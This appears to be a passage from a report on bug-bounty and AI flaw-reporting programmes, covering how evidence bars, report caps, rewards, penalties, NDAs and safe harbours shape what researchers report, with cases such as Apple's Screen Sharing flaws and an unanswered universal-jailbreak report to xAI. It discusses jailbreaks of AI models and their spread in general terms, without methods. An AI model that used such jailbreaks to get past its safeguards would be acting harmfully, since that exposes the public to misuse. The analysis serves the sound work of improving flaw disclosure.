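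Staff can look for wrongly closed reports by re-examining a sample of them, but that won't reveal flaws nobody reported. A programme can roughly estimate how many of these exist by comparing two separate searches, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose a developer's own testers find 40 flaws and outsiders report 30, including 12 that the testers also found. The outsiders found 30 per cent of the testers' 40 flaws. If they found the same share of all flaws, there are 100 in total. Together the two groups found 58, which leaves 42 that nobody has reported. The true number is probably higher, because both groups tend to find the easy flaws. The method also requires staff to recognise when two reports describe the same flaw, which is hard with jailbreaks.

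### Flaws that nobody reports

Pedro Vilaça, a veteran researcher of Apple's software, found a serious flaw in Screen Sharing, the macOS feature that lets someone control a Mac from another computer. An attacker who could reach such a Mac over a network could read any file on it without a password. Vilaça did not tell Apple. According to Fitzl's *Inside the screensharingd bugs*, he found on 27 July 2026 that Apple's latest update had removed the flaw anyway, apparently as a side effect of fixing less serious ones. Apple's notes listed three Screen Sharing fixes but did not mention a password bypass. Calif, a security firm that studied the update, adds in *No Country for Old Passwords* that Apple has never said whether it knew what it had fixed.

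The public knows about this miss only because Vilaça wrote about it two days later. He had earlier counted about 40,000 Macs with Screen Sharing reachable from the internet. It is unclear how long the flaw had exposed them, whether anyone else had used it, or why he kept it to himself. He had a working demonstration, so a lower standard of evidence would probably not have led him to report it.

If Vilaça had reported the first flaw privately, Apple's engineers might have found a second one sooner. The second flaw, in the same source file, let an attacker sign in with only a username. Calif thinks Vilaça's article probably sent people back to the code, where they found it. Apple released an emergency fix on 6 August. By 12 August, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre was reporting attacks in which intruders used the second flaw to take complete control of Macs and install cryptocurrency-mining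 software. The attackers may have learned about the flaw from the fix, since Calif built a working attack in about four hours by comparing the old and new versions of the software.

### Reports stopped at intake

In June 2026, Apple began to limit how many reports a researcher could have open at once. Researchers who reach the limit must wait 30 days before sending more, unless Apple grants them a higher quota. 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings* summarises a Financial Times report on the limit. Bynario, a seven-person security company in Milan, had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 possible macOS flaws in three weeks. The limit stopped it from reporting at least one serious flaw, which could give an attacker full control of a Mac. Apple contacted Bynario after the newspaper took up the case.

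Accounts of the details conflict. MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) says Bynario sent five reports that year before it reached the limit, whereas Sims, in *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*, says the limit blocked those five. TechRadar's *A potentially dangerous macOS security flaw went unreported* identifies the blocked finding as CVE-2026-43760, one of the Screen Sharing flaws that Apple fixed on 27 July. If that is correct, the limit delayed the report by less than two months. But a week after that fix, 9to5Mac wrote that Apple was still reviewing the finding, which would be odd if Apple had already patched it.

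Apple may also have learned of CVE-2026-43760 from someone else. *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Apple's advisory credits two other researchers alongside Bynario's founder. MITRE's *CVE-2026-43760* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue, shows that Apple reserved the number on 1 May, before the limit existed. This is only weak evidence that Apple already knew of the flaw, because companies often reserve numbers in batches. An attacker would also have needed a separate Screen Sharing password to exploit it. The case therefore shows that the limit kept out a real finding, but not that anyone was harmed as a result.

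The case is still a warning about limits on volume, which apply however good a report is. To screen out bad reports, Apple already required a working exploit or a reliable proof of concept, and Ticong reports that if someone keeps sending in AI findings without validating them, Apple may put that person's open reports on hold for 180 days. The new limit also affects researchers who meet that requirement and find many flaws. Apple says researchers can easily request a higher quota at any time, but it is unclear whether Bynario did, or how readily Apple grants such requests. HotHardware gives the blocked flaw an estimated black-market value of $100,000 to $200,000, which doesn't measure the harm to Mac owners. But if the harm were only $100,000 and nobody else would have caught the flaw, a $200 check would have been worthwhile if the report had a 0.2 per cent chance of being real.

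Programmes can also miss real issues by excluding reports because of how researchers found the flaws. Munro (2026), in *AI noise and the effect it’s having on vulnerability disclosure programs*, recommends that programmes exclude findings driven by AI, or at least require researchers to combine similar ones. He wrote this in January, before curl and other projects saw AI-written reports improve. By July, a full exclusion would have kept out Bynario's report of CVE-2026-43760, which the company found with GPT-5.5. Combining similar findings would have done much less damage.

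Munro also warns that a programme with a narrow scope can easily exclude important findings by accident. OpenAI nearly did this in July 2026, when three researchers from the security company Hacktron exploited a flaw in how OpenAI's public discussion forum processed images, then used a fault in the company's login system to take over employees' accounts and reach its private code. They proposed a harmless change to the code as proof and reported the break-in. OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours and paid them $6,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*.

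InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026) reports that the payment covered only the login fault because the forum was outside the bounty's scope. A more cautious researcher might have stopped after finding the image flaw, with no way of knowing that it led to the company's code. OpenAI might have accepted her out-of-scope report about the forum, but its rules would have given her little reason to send it.

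### Reports wrongly closed or never answered

In August 2013, Khalil Shreateh, a Palestinian programmer, told Facebook that he could post on any user's page. As evidence, he sent a link to a post he had made on a stranger's page. The employee who opened the link couldn't see the post, and Facebook replied that this was not a bug. Shreateh then used the flaw to post on the page of Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg. The company quickly fixed the flaw but refused to pay Shreateh because he had tested it on real people's accounts. A Facebook engineer later said that his team received hundreds of reports a day, many of them nonsense, and should have asked Shreateh for more detail.

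Vasily Kravets had a similar experience in 2019 with Valve, which runs the computer game shop Steam. He reported that a program already running on a Windows PC could use Steam to take full control of the machine. Triagers at HackerOne, which hosted Valve's bounty, closed the report as out of scope. Kravets published the flaw in August, and Valve fixed it but banned him from its programme. He then found a second flaw and published that too, since he could no longer report it. Valve admitted that turning him away was a mistake. It had meant its rule to exclude only attacks in which Steam starts malicious software already on the computer, and it rewrote the rule.

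Neither flaw is known to have led to attacks on users. Facebook closed a report that had too little evidence, when one question might have settled the matter. Kravets supplied good evidence, but his report was rejected because of a badly written exclusion. Munro, whose company finds and reports vulnerabilities, says that junior analysts at bounty platforms do not always recognise how severe a flaw is. He wants researchers to be able to report flaws directly to the affected organisation.

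A developer can also miss an issue without closing the report. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and had received only an automated reply when he and Gleave published their account ten months later. xAI may have fixed the jailbreak without telling him, which would be discourteous but not a missed issue. It would be a missed issue if nobody read the email, and xAI might not be able to tell from its own records which happened.

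### What makes a missed issue expensive

The loss depends partly on how long the flaw stays open, and it can grow faster than the delay. Suppose attackers have a 5 per cent chance of discovering a flaw each month and exploit it from then until the developer fixes it. If the fix takes six months, attackers will exploit the flaw for about 0.7 months on average. If it takes twelve months, the average is about 2.8 months, four times as long, because attackers have more time both to find the flaw and to use it.

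Some flaws harm people by accident, without an attacker. Suppose the fault behind the stranger's invoice exposes someone's data once in every million replies, and the chatbot gives ten million replies a day. Ten people's data would leak every day, or about 900 people's over three months. The researcher would have seen only one of those leaks, and the customers who saw the others might have assumed the chatbot was making things up.

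A flaw in installed software also stays open on each computer until its owner updates it, and owners judge the urgency partly by what the developer tells them. Apple described CVE-2026-43760 as a flaw that might let an app reach sensitive user data. Fitzl reports that Bynario objected, saying an attacker could use it to run commands with full control of the machine. A developer can therefore fix a flaw and still leave people exposed by underrating it. AI developers can avoid this delay when a model runs on their own servers, because they can change it for everyone at once, but not when people have already downloaded the model's weights.

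Turning away a report does more damage if attackers are likely to find the flaw themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Attackers could plausibly find many of the same jailbreaks. But one that took an expert months to discover might stay secret for a long time if the expert keeps quiet.

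But a researcher whose report is rejected or ignored may not keep the flaw secret. Munro warns that frustrated researchers publish important vulnerabilities before there is a fix, or sell them to criminals who trade in access to other people's systems. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many people who find jailbreaks already post them on the social network X. Rejecting a correct report can be worse than never receiving it if attackers then learn of the flaw from the person who reported it.

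A jailbreak may also work on other developers' models. If the developer that receives the report wrongly closes it, it won't know to warn the others. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged for its members to share such information, but that only helps once one of them has recognised the problem. The researcher who reported the jailbreak could contact each company herself, unless a non-disclosure agreement forbids it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether the agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for biological and other weapons risks would allow her to do so.

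### Who pays

Developers pay for nearly all the work of handling reports, but other people bear much of the harm from missed issues.

| Cost | Who mainly bears it |
|---|---|
| Checking reports, including false alarms | The developer |
| Fixing flaws and paying rewards | The developer |
| Leaked data or hijacked accounts | Users |
| Crimes committed with a jailbroken model | Victims, who may never have used it |
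| The same flaw in other companies' models | Those companies, their users and the public |
| Lawsuits, lost customers and government action | The developer, if the miss becomes known |

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. It can lead even a developer that calculates carefully to set its bar too high. In the earlier example, a $200 check that prevents a $10,000 loss is worthwhile if a report has more than a 2 per cent chance of being real. If the developer bears only a tenth of that loss, checking a real report saves it $1,000, so its threshold is 20 per cent. Checking a report with a 2 to 20 per cent chance of being real is therefore worthwhile for society but not for the developer.

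The hundred invoice reports, three of them real, fall into this gap. Checking them all costs the developer $20,000 but saves it only $3,000, a tenth of the $30,000 in losses. That share is invented, and the real share must vary widely. A company might bear most of the loss from a data leak if its business customers would leave over it. It would probably bear much less of the harm from an attack planned with its chatbot, especially if nobody learned which chatbot the attackers had used.

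The developer's loss can also exceed the harm from the issue itself. The US government's action over the Amazon report cost Anthropic more than two weeks of Claude Fable 5 sales, although Anthropic considered the jailbreak harmless. A developer that expects such a reaction has a strong reason to look into even doubtful reports about hacking, but much less reason to look into reports on subjects that officials aren't watching.

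### Liability and publicity

The threat of lawsuits should make developers more careful, because it makes them pay for harm to others, but it may also make them reluctant to learn about flaws. An injured person who sues for negligence generally has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is easier with proof that the developer knew of the danger. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a 2024 warning by legal scholars that a record of a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence", and infer that developers have a perverse incentive not to acknowledge jailbreak reports.

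They cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to advanced AI, as evidence that developers worry about liability. OpenAI retreated from that position after public criticism, while Anthropic had lobbied against the bill from the start. The testimony shows that liability matters to OpenAI, but not that any developer has ignored a report because of it. Overworked staff would explain xAI's silence just as well.

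Ignoring an email is also a poor legal defence. The sender has a copy and perhaps an automated receipt, and a court may consider what the developer should have known as well as what it knew. A developer that received a warning and did nothing could look worse than one that investigated and made a reasonable mistake. Fear of liability is a more convincing explanation for why a developer might never open a channel, or might word its scope to keep awkward reports out. Limiting liability would weaken this motive, but it would also reduce the share of the harm that the developer pays for. Courts or legislators could instead give developers credit for investigating reports promptly, which would reward them for learning about flaws.

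Concern for its reputation can also discourage or encourage a developer to act on a report. Developers like to say that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to dispute the severity of a successful jailbreak. But a miss that becomes public is embarrassing, and publicity often gets results. Apple contacted Bynario after the Financial Times became involved, and Facebook acted once Shreateh had posted on Zuckerberg's page. Bynario and Shreateh could both demonstrate their findings. The researcher with one strange reply and forty ordinary ones has little to show a newspaper, so ignoring her is much less likely to embarrass a developer.

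## How does the bar change what researchers submit?

A programme's bar affects what people submit as well as what staff accept. Someone with a doubtful finding has to guess how likely it is to be real, what she would gain if it is, and what she would lose if it isn't. If reporting doesn't seem worth the risk, she won't submit the finding.

Let p be her estimate of the chance that the programme will confirm the finding, R the reward for a valid report, e the cost of writing and sending it, and k the penalty for an invalid one. On average she gains p × R and pays e + (1 − p) × k, so submitting pays when

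p > (e + k) / (R + k)

The reward can include public credit or the satisfaction of getting something fixed, and the penalty can be lost reputation or a limit on future reports. The time she spent finding the flaw doesn't count, because she can't get it back whether or not she reports it. The dollar figures here and below are invented.

| Reporter | Reward (R) | Effort (e) | Penalty (k) | Submitting pays above |
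|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful person, paid | $500 | $50 | none | 10% |
| Careful person, paid, with a penalty | $500 | $50 | $100 | 25% |
| AI-written report, paid | $500 | $1 | none | 0.2% |
| AI-written report, paid, with a penalty | $500 | $1 | $100 | 17% |
| Careful person, unpaid | credit worth $60 | $50 | none | 83% |
| Three sentences, unpaid | credit worth $60 | $5 | none | 8% |

Someone who can produce reports for a dollar each will send any report with more than a 0.2 per cent chance of success. At that rate, 500 reports earn one reward, and if each takes $200 to check, they cost the programme $100,000. A rule requiring a working demonstration doesn't change this, because the sender faces no penalty for ignoring it.

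A penalty helps because it raises the threshold for submitting from 0.2 to 17 per cent for someone whose reports take little effort. But it only works on people who care about it. Someone who can open a new account after every rejection faces almost no penalty, while a researcher with ten years of good reports has a lot to lose. A penalty can therefore stop careful researchers from reporting findings they are unsure of, while doing little to reduce bad reports from careless people.

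Many AI safety channels offer no reward, so they are likely to lose the uncertain findings that a low bar is supposed to bring in. If a report takes a careful researcher $50 worth of effort and earns her $60 worth of credit when she is right, she will report only what she is at least 83 per cent sure about. Asking for less work helps a great deal, because a three-sentence report is worth sending even if she is only 8 per cent sure.

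Even that wouldn't persuade the researcher with the stranger's invoice to report it for credit alone, because reports like hers have only a 3 per cent chance of being real. She might report it anyway if she cares about the stranger. If stopping a leak is worth $200 to her, a report that costs her $5 is worth sending when it has at least a 2.5 per cent chance of being real. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) quotes a bug hunter who reports flaws regardless of payment because "I just want to make companies secure."

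### Getting researchers to check their own findings

A researcher can also check a finding before she reports it. A check that settles whether the finding is real spares her the effort (e) and penalty (k) of a false report, so it is worth up to (1 − p) × (e + k) to her. If a report costs her one dollar of effort and has a 5 per cent chance of being real, the check is worth up to 95 cents with no penalty and about $96 with a $100 penalty.

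*Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) presents a formal model in which researchers divide their time between looking for possible vulnerabilities and checking the ones they have found. They discard those they have shown to be false and report the rest, including any they haven't checked. The organisation pays a bounty for each valid report and bears a cost for processing every report.

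Without a penalty, these researchers do no checking, because it takes time and never raises their income. Laszka and his co-authors compare three remedies. An organisation can set an accuracy threshold and accept reports only from people whose share of valid reports is high enough. It can limit how many reports each person may send. Or it can deduct money for each invalid report, a policy they call a validation reward.

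In their numerical example, a fifth of all discoveries are real, and a valid report is worth ten times the cost of processing a report. The table shows how much each policy, at its best setting, increases the organisation's net benefit, first when all researchers are equally good at checking and then when some are much worse.

| Policy | Researchers equally good at checking | Some much worse at checking |
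|---|---|---|
| Accuracy threshold | 70% | 31% |
| Limit on reports per person | 55% | 13% |
| Deduction for invalid reports | 69% | 52% |

The deduction works best in a mixed group because each person can decide how much checking is worth doing. The limit on reports is the riskiest choice because setting it even slightly too low suppresses good work and can leave the organisation worse off than having no policy. When the bounty is too small, none of the policies helps, and the strict ones can drive researchers away.

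The gains in the table come with a loss of real findings. The best accuracy threshold in the first column requires 74 per cent of a person's reports to be valid. Under the model's formulas, that threshold cuts invalid reports by about 93 per cent, but it also cuts valid ones by about 24 per cent, because people search less when they have to check each discovery. The organisation still gains overall, but only because the model values a valid report at ten times the processing cost. If the ratio were fifty to one, as in the earlier example of a $200 check that could prevent a $10,000 loss, the same threshold and bounty would leave the organisation about 18 per cent worse off. It could recover some of this by raising the bounty or lowering the threshold.

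HackerOne's experience suggests that accuracy requirements and report limits reduce invalid reports. According to figures that Laszka and colleagues collected, 54 per cent of reports on the platform were invalid before it began to tackle the problem, and around 25 per cent were invalid after it introduced these policies. HackerOne supplied both numbers, and they don't show how many valid reports it lost.

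The model applies only partly to AI flaws. It assumes that a researcher can confirm or rule out any finding if she spends enough time on it, which is roughly true of a bug in public code. But the researcher with the invoice could rerun her prompt for a week without learning whether the server had mixed up two sessions. If she faces a penalty for being wrong, she can't respond by checking more carefully, so she will probably say nothing. The model also leaves out the effort of writing a report and the fear of legal trouble, both of which discourage researchers who are unsure.

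### What higher rewards bring in

Raising the reward lowers the threshold for everyone. If R doubles from $500 to $1,000, the threshold for the careful person in the first row of the table falls from 10 per cent to 5. We might therefore expect more people to submit, and more doubtful reports.

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) tests part of this using a change to Google's main bounty. In July 2024, Google raised the top reward from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the lowest tier unchanged. The team, mostly based at Google, compared the months before and after the change, using 957 confirmed vulnerabilities from 487 researchers.

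The average monthly number of vulnerabilities rose by about 13, or 37 per cent, but the statistical tests don't clearly show that the higher rewards caused the rise. The evidence is better for the most valuable findings. Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, while the average payment for them rose about two and a half times. The number of high-severity vulnerabilities rose less, by 55 per cent, although the average payment for them more than tripled.

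The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but a small group of unusually productive researchers arrived, and existing participants found more of the most valuable vulnerabilities. Wang and colleagues suggest that the programme attracts both professionals, who look for vulnerabilities for a living and go where the pay is good, and incidental researchers, who are the majority and come across a problem while using a product. Incidental researchers need enough money to make writing the report worthwhile, but paying them more changes little because they weren't looking for flaws.

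This explanation fits the data, though the study had no information about individual motives. If it is right, a developer that wants ordinary users to report strange replies should focus on making reports easy to send. High rewards are better suited to getting experts to attack a particular safeguard.

The study can't show whether higher rewards also brought in more false alarms, because it counts only confirmed vulnerabilities. It also ends in December 2024, before AI tools made reports so easy to write.

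Rewards have to keep rising to hold experts' attention. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied public bounties on HackerOne in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* According to Laszka's paper, they found that rewards did not keep up with the growing difficulty of finding vulnerabilities, so researchers tended to move to newly launched programmes.

The size of the crowd matters because different people find different flaws. In a code-review experiment that Laszka's paper describes, none of 30 participants found all seven vulnerabilities in a small web application, but a random half of them would together have found all seven about 95 per cent of the time. If the bar keeps many people away, the remaining experts could therefore miss some flaws. However, *How to Make My Bug Bounty Cost-effective?*, which analyses bounties as a game between researchers and an organisation, finds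 that a larger or more skilled crowd doesn't necessarily reduce costs. Whether it does depends partly on how quickly the organisation can fix what the crowd finds.

### Silence and unclear scope

To find out what puts bug hunters off, Akgul and colleagues had 56 hunters list the factors that matter to them, 159 rate those factors, and 24 explain their views in interviews. The hunters rated slow or missing responses as their biggest difficulty. By the study's statistical model, a hunter would rate this as a bigger problem than legal threats about 82 per cent of the time.

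Researchers can expect less reward from a programme that leaves some valid reports unanswered. If it answers only half of them, a $500 bounty for a valid report has an expected value of $250, and the careful person's threshold for reporting rises from 10 to 20 per cent. Silence discourages reporting more in an unpaid channel. If only four in five valid reports lead to any credit, the expected value of credit worth $60 falls to $48, which is less than the $50 her effort is worth. She then has no selfish reason to report even a flaw she is certain about.

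Unclear scope also leads people to hold findings back. Ten of the 24 interviewees described frustrating experiences with imprecise rules, and two said they might not report a potential bug, to avoid a dispute about scope. Two people are too few to show how common this is, but their accounts are direct evidence that a programme may lose real findings without turning anyone away. For AI, Longpre and colleagues found in a survey that many researchers didn't know the OpenAI and Anthropic channels existed.

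The hunters rated reputation as one of the least important benefits of the work, so a penalty in reputation points may deter fewer people than platforms expect. HackerOne gives seven points for a resolved report and deducts five for one that is "not applicable", so on points alone, a report is worth sending if it has more than a 42 per cent chance of success. Hunters who ignore the points won't use that threshold, and those who depend on a good record for invitations to private programmes may use a higher one.

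Akgul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reach people who wanted to take part but never managed to, so their results mostly reflect the experience of people who put up with these problems.

### Legal risk and confidentiality

A correct report can bring legal trouble as easily as a mistaken one, so the risk adds to e in the formula. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that reporting will lose her an account or a contract worth $5,000. That adds $50 to her costs and raises the careful person's threshold from 10 to 20 per cent. In an unpaid channel, she would bear $100 in costs for credit worth $60, so she would have no selfish reason to report, even if she were certain she was right.

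AI researchers have reason to worry about losing their accounts. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reported that companies had suspended researchers' accounts during good-faith work, without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. A researcher can't study a closed model without an account, so a suspension can end several projects at once. Safety testers are especially likely to be suspended because their tests often break usage policies.

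They describe several ways researchers adapt. Some wait to see whether others get into trouble, then copy what proved safe. Some study harmless prompts instead of dangerous ones. Others share a sensitive finding only with close contacts, so the developer may hear about it late or never. These observations come from informal discussions among the 23 authors and their colleagues, so they are a good guide to the kinds of problem but not to how common each one is.

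The paper asks developers for a legal safe harbour and also a technical one, which would protect researchers' accounts. Developers could either let universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. A promise not to sue does little to help a researcher whose account was closed by an automated system.

Progress since then has mostly been legal. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. HackerOne (2026) announced its safe harbour for AI research in January 2026, and CyberScoop describes it as an extension of earlier protections for security research. One of those protections was the US Justice Department's 2022 decision not to prosecute good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. But that decision doesn't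 stop a company from suing. The department also defines such research as work on security flaws, so someone who tests whether a chatbot will give dangerous medical advice can't be sure the decision covers her.

It is hard to say how much these protections increase reporting. Six of the 24 bug hunters whom Akgul and colleagues interviewed wouldn't consider a programme without a safe harbour. Yet legal threats ranked second from last among the difficulties that 159 bug hunters rated. The two results are compatible if hunters mostly choose programmes where they already feel safe. Researchers who study a particular AI model can't choose this way, because only its developer can give them permission.

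Confidentiality agreements usually leave the payment unchanged but take away the right to publish, which for an academic may be most of the reward. Suppose a report takes $50 of effort, and a researcher values a $500 bounty and a publication at $2,000 together. Reporting is worth her effort if she expects at least a 2.5 per cent chance of being rewarded. If she can't publish, that threshold rises to 10 per cent. The agreement may also deter her from looking for issues at all, since developers ask her to sign it when she joins.

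Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that readers of the technology forum Hacker News largely criticized the nondisclosure agreement in OpenAI's biology bounty. One wrote that the work was well within their interests but "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask." Forum commenters are not a fair sample of potential participants, and neither developer has published how many people declined to sign.

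Developers have a good reason to keep some details secret, because a working jailbreak for weapons questions is dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and propose a narrower confidentiality agreement that would cover the full prompts and the harmful output. Once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed, researchers could describe their work in general terms. They could tell governments and other affected developers at any time. This would preserve much of the value of publishing without giving attackers a method, although even a general description can help someone who already knows the field.

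### The 2025 proposal for flaw reporting

In 2025, 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and policy published *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposes changes to the whole process. In their summary of the paper, Longpre and Appel say many researchers don't report the flaws they find, or tell only one of several affected companies.

Under the proposal, researchers would fill out a standard flaw report giving the system, the time, a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it and the policy it violates. Developers would promise not to take legal action unless they had evidence that a researcher had broken their rules. They would also open a channel that accepts anonymous reports and allows follow-up conversation, and consider paying for reports of safety flaws as well as security flaws. A new coordination centre would pass each report to every organisation that needs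 it, set a period of secrecy for sensitive flaws and help to negotiate extensions.

In the formula, a standard form that several developers accept lowers e, a safe harbour removes much of the legal risk, and a flaw bounty raises R. The safe harbour is particularly useful to a researcher who is unsure of her finding, because it protects her if she followed the rules, even if she was wrong. An anonymous channel would also let her submit a mistaken report without harming her reputation, though it would make credit or a reward harder to collect.

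Asking reporters to state how often a bad output appears, however, makes reporting harder. The researcher with the invoice could write "once in forty-one attempts" because she happened to keep count, but someone who closed the window in alarm after the first reply has no rate to give. If developers require this field, they will raise the bar for the people the proposal is meant to encourage.

Nobody has yet measured whether these changes bring in more real findings. Some of the same researchers have since built a reporting tool, FLARE-AI, but the survey and consultations behind it don't provide a before-and-after comparison.

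### Publishing, selling and leaving

A researcher who decides against reporting can still publish the finding, sell it or keep it to herself. How sure she is of the finding affects which of these she prefers.

Publishing requires the least evidence. A screenshot that would fail every programme's reproduction test is enough for a post on X, where the author gets attention at once and no triager can close the report. A high bar is therefore risky for jailbreaks, because if a developer says it doesn't want partial or unreliable ones, the people who find them lose little by posting them, and others can then improve the technique. The researcher with the invoice has a better reason to keep quiet, since she would be publishing a stranger's address.

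Selling a jailbreak or bug is mainly an option for people with strong findings, because a buyer will want proof. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic has warned that a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on a black market if no legitimate, well-paid channel exists. One bug hunter in the study by Akgul and colleagues said that exploiting bugs becomes more tempting when a programme frustrates them. A lower evidence bar would do little about either problem, because these people could already meet a high one, and faster answers and better pay would help more.

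For most doubtful findings, a researcher who doesn't submit a report will probably tell no one. Staying silent has no downside for her, and she can tell herself that the finding was probably wrong.

A low bar can also drive away the most experienced researchers if doubtful reports delay responses to everyone. In Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (May 2026), Shubham Shah, a well-known researcher who co-founded the security company Assetnote, complains that organisations now take far longer to review legitimate reports. He says that "the joy of reporting vulnerabilities to bug bounties is quickly dissipating". He doesn't expect to keep sending his best original work to certain programmes he has contributed to for a decade, as long as they can't tell him apart from someone with no credibility.

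This is one researcher's account, and he doesn't say how many reports he has withheld. But the mechanism is plausible, and losing even a few such people could mean losing many findings. In Google's data, a small number of highly productive newcomers accounted for much of the increase in findings after the rewards went up. If slow answers halve the value of a bounty to an expert, she can move to an invitation-only programme, while someone sending one-dollar reports will barely notice the delay. The public queue then gets worse, which gives other experts a reason to leave.

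GitHub responded to the same flood of reports by requiring a working proof of concept that shows a concrete effect on security, according to Help Net Security. GitHub also warns that reports in categories it has already excluded may harm the sender's standing on HackerOne. These changes should shorten the queue for people like Shah, who can supply a demonstration, but they clearly discourage someone with a single unexplained sighting from reporting it. The curl project instead risked losing its best reporters when it stopped paying, on Stenberg's theory that they would still come forward.

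### Medicine and aviation, where regulators ask for suspicions

Some older reporting systems ask for findings that people are unsure about. The UK set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The medicines regulator asks health workers and patients to report suspected side effects, and tells them they needn't be certain that the medicine was the cause. For new medicines, which carry a black triangle, it asks for reports of every suspected reaction, even minor ones. It keeps the identities of reporters and patients confidential.

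Even with a bar this low, most adverse drug reactions go unreported. A 2006 review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir covered 37 studies from 12 countries, including the UK, and found a median under-reporting rate of 94 per cent. In the general-practice studies that compared all reactions with serious ones, the median rates were 95 per cent and 80 per cent respectively.

Doctors get almost nothing for a report, so the formula predicts that a small amount of effort will deter them. Another obstacle is diffidence, the fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion. It was a factor in nearly three quarters of the studies that Elena López-González and her colleagues reviewed in 2009 on why health professionals fail to report. So people may hold back doubtful findings even after the regulator has told them that doubt is fine. An AI developer that lowers the bar in its written policy should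 expect the same, especially if its triagers then close such reports with a label like "not applicable".

The US vaccine system, VAERS, accepts reports from anyone and doesn't require evidence that the vaccine caused the problem. The law requires health workers to report certain events, and the government keeps patients' identities confidential. Steven Rosenthal and Robert Chen estimated in 1995 that the system received reports of about 70 per cent of polio cases caused by the oral vaccine, but less than 1 per cent of rashes after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. People evidently apply their own severity bar when the system doesn't set one. That is reassuring if they can recognise a serious case, as doctors can with polio, but less so for AI flaws, because one misplaced invoice may be the only visible sign of a fault that exposes every customer.

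NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System offers a much stronger incentive to report. It began in 1976, after an airliner hit a mountain near Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided a crash. Their company warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

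NASA asks pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics to describe any event or situation they think could compromise safety. They can report even if nobody was hurt, and they don't have to prove anything. NASA removes names and other identifying details, and the aviation regulator may not use the reports to punish people, except for accidents or crimes. A pilot who broke a rule unintentionally can also avoid the penalty by reporting within ten days, provided she has no other violation in the past five years.

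The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, which shows that people will send large numbers of unproven reports, many about their own mistakes, when reporting protects them. Nobody knows how many hazards go unreported, so this figure doesn't give a rate like the one for medicines.

The protection works because it doesn't depend on being right. If reporting brings a benefit B whether or not the finding is valid, the threshold becomes

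p > (e + k − B) / (R + k)

If B is larger than the effort and the penalty combined, reporting is worthwhile however doubtful the finding. A cash payment for every report would have the same effect on the formula, but people would send junk to collect it. Legal protection is useful only to someone worried about a possible violation. Anthropic offers a small version of this protection through its exception for accidental access to other people's data, which researchers must report. The researcher with the invoice therefore has a reason to report it whether or not the stranger exists.

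Medical regulators look for patterns across many reports. One patient's headache after a new pill is weak evidence that the pill caused it, because people get headaches anyway. In 1999, US health officials recommended suspending use of a new rotavirus vaccine after VAERS had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel blockage in vaccinated infants. Further studies confirmed the link, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine. By contrast, a single report of an AI flaw can be enough. If the invoice came from another customer's session, an engineer with the server logs can confirm it from one timestamp.

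This may make it matter more when someone who sees an AI flaw doesn't report it. Suppose only 6 per cent of the people who see a problem report it, as the median for side effects would suggest. If 50 people see it and decide independently, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one will report it. The chance is 46 per cent if ten people see it, and 6 per cent if one person does. A fault that leaks ten customers' data every day would probably produce a report within a week, if the programme accepts such reports. A jailbreak that took one expert months to find has a single witness, so the developer depends on her to report it.

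Some AI flaws, like drug side effects, are hard to recognise from a single report. One piece of bad medical advice from a chatbot may be an isolated error, but fifty similar complaints suggest a consistent fault in the model. Such reports can be worth keeping even when each is too weak to act on alone, because a programme that rejects each one for lack of proof will miss the pattern.

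## How can a programme accept doubtful reports without being overwhelmed?

A programme can accept doubtful reports without fully investigating each one. Staff acknowledge every report, sort it with a few questions, merge duplicates and spend a few minutes deciding whether it deserves more attention. They try to reproduce the promising ones, rate how serious they are and send everyone an answer. The workload stays manageable if few reports reach the most time-consuming stages, but staff may discard real issues in the early ones.

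### How Chromium sorts its reports

Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, receives hundreds of bug reports a week. Two engineers at a time, called shepherds, sort the security reports during working hours. Chromium's *Security Shepherd* reminds them that they can't investigate everything and should use their time where it most improves users' security. They look first at reports from corporate security teams, which usually concern attacks already under way, at reports from people who have found valid bugs before, and at claims that would be severe if true.

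A shepherd first skims the report and closes it if it is spam, unlikely to be a real bug, or about another product. If the bug seems real but has no security consequences, the shepherd reclassifies it as an ordinary bug and makes it public.

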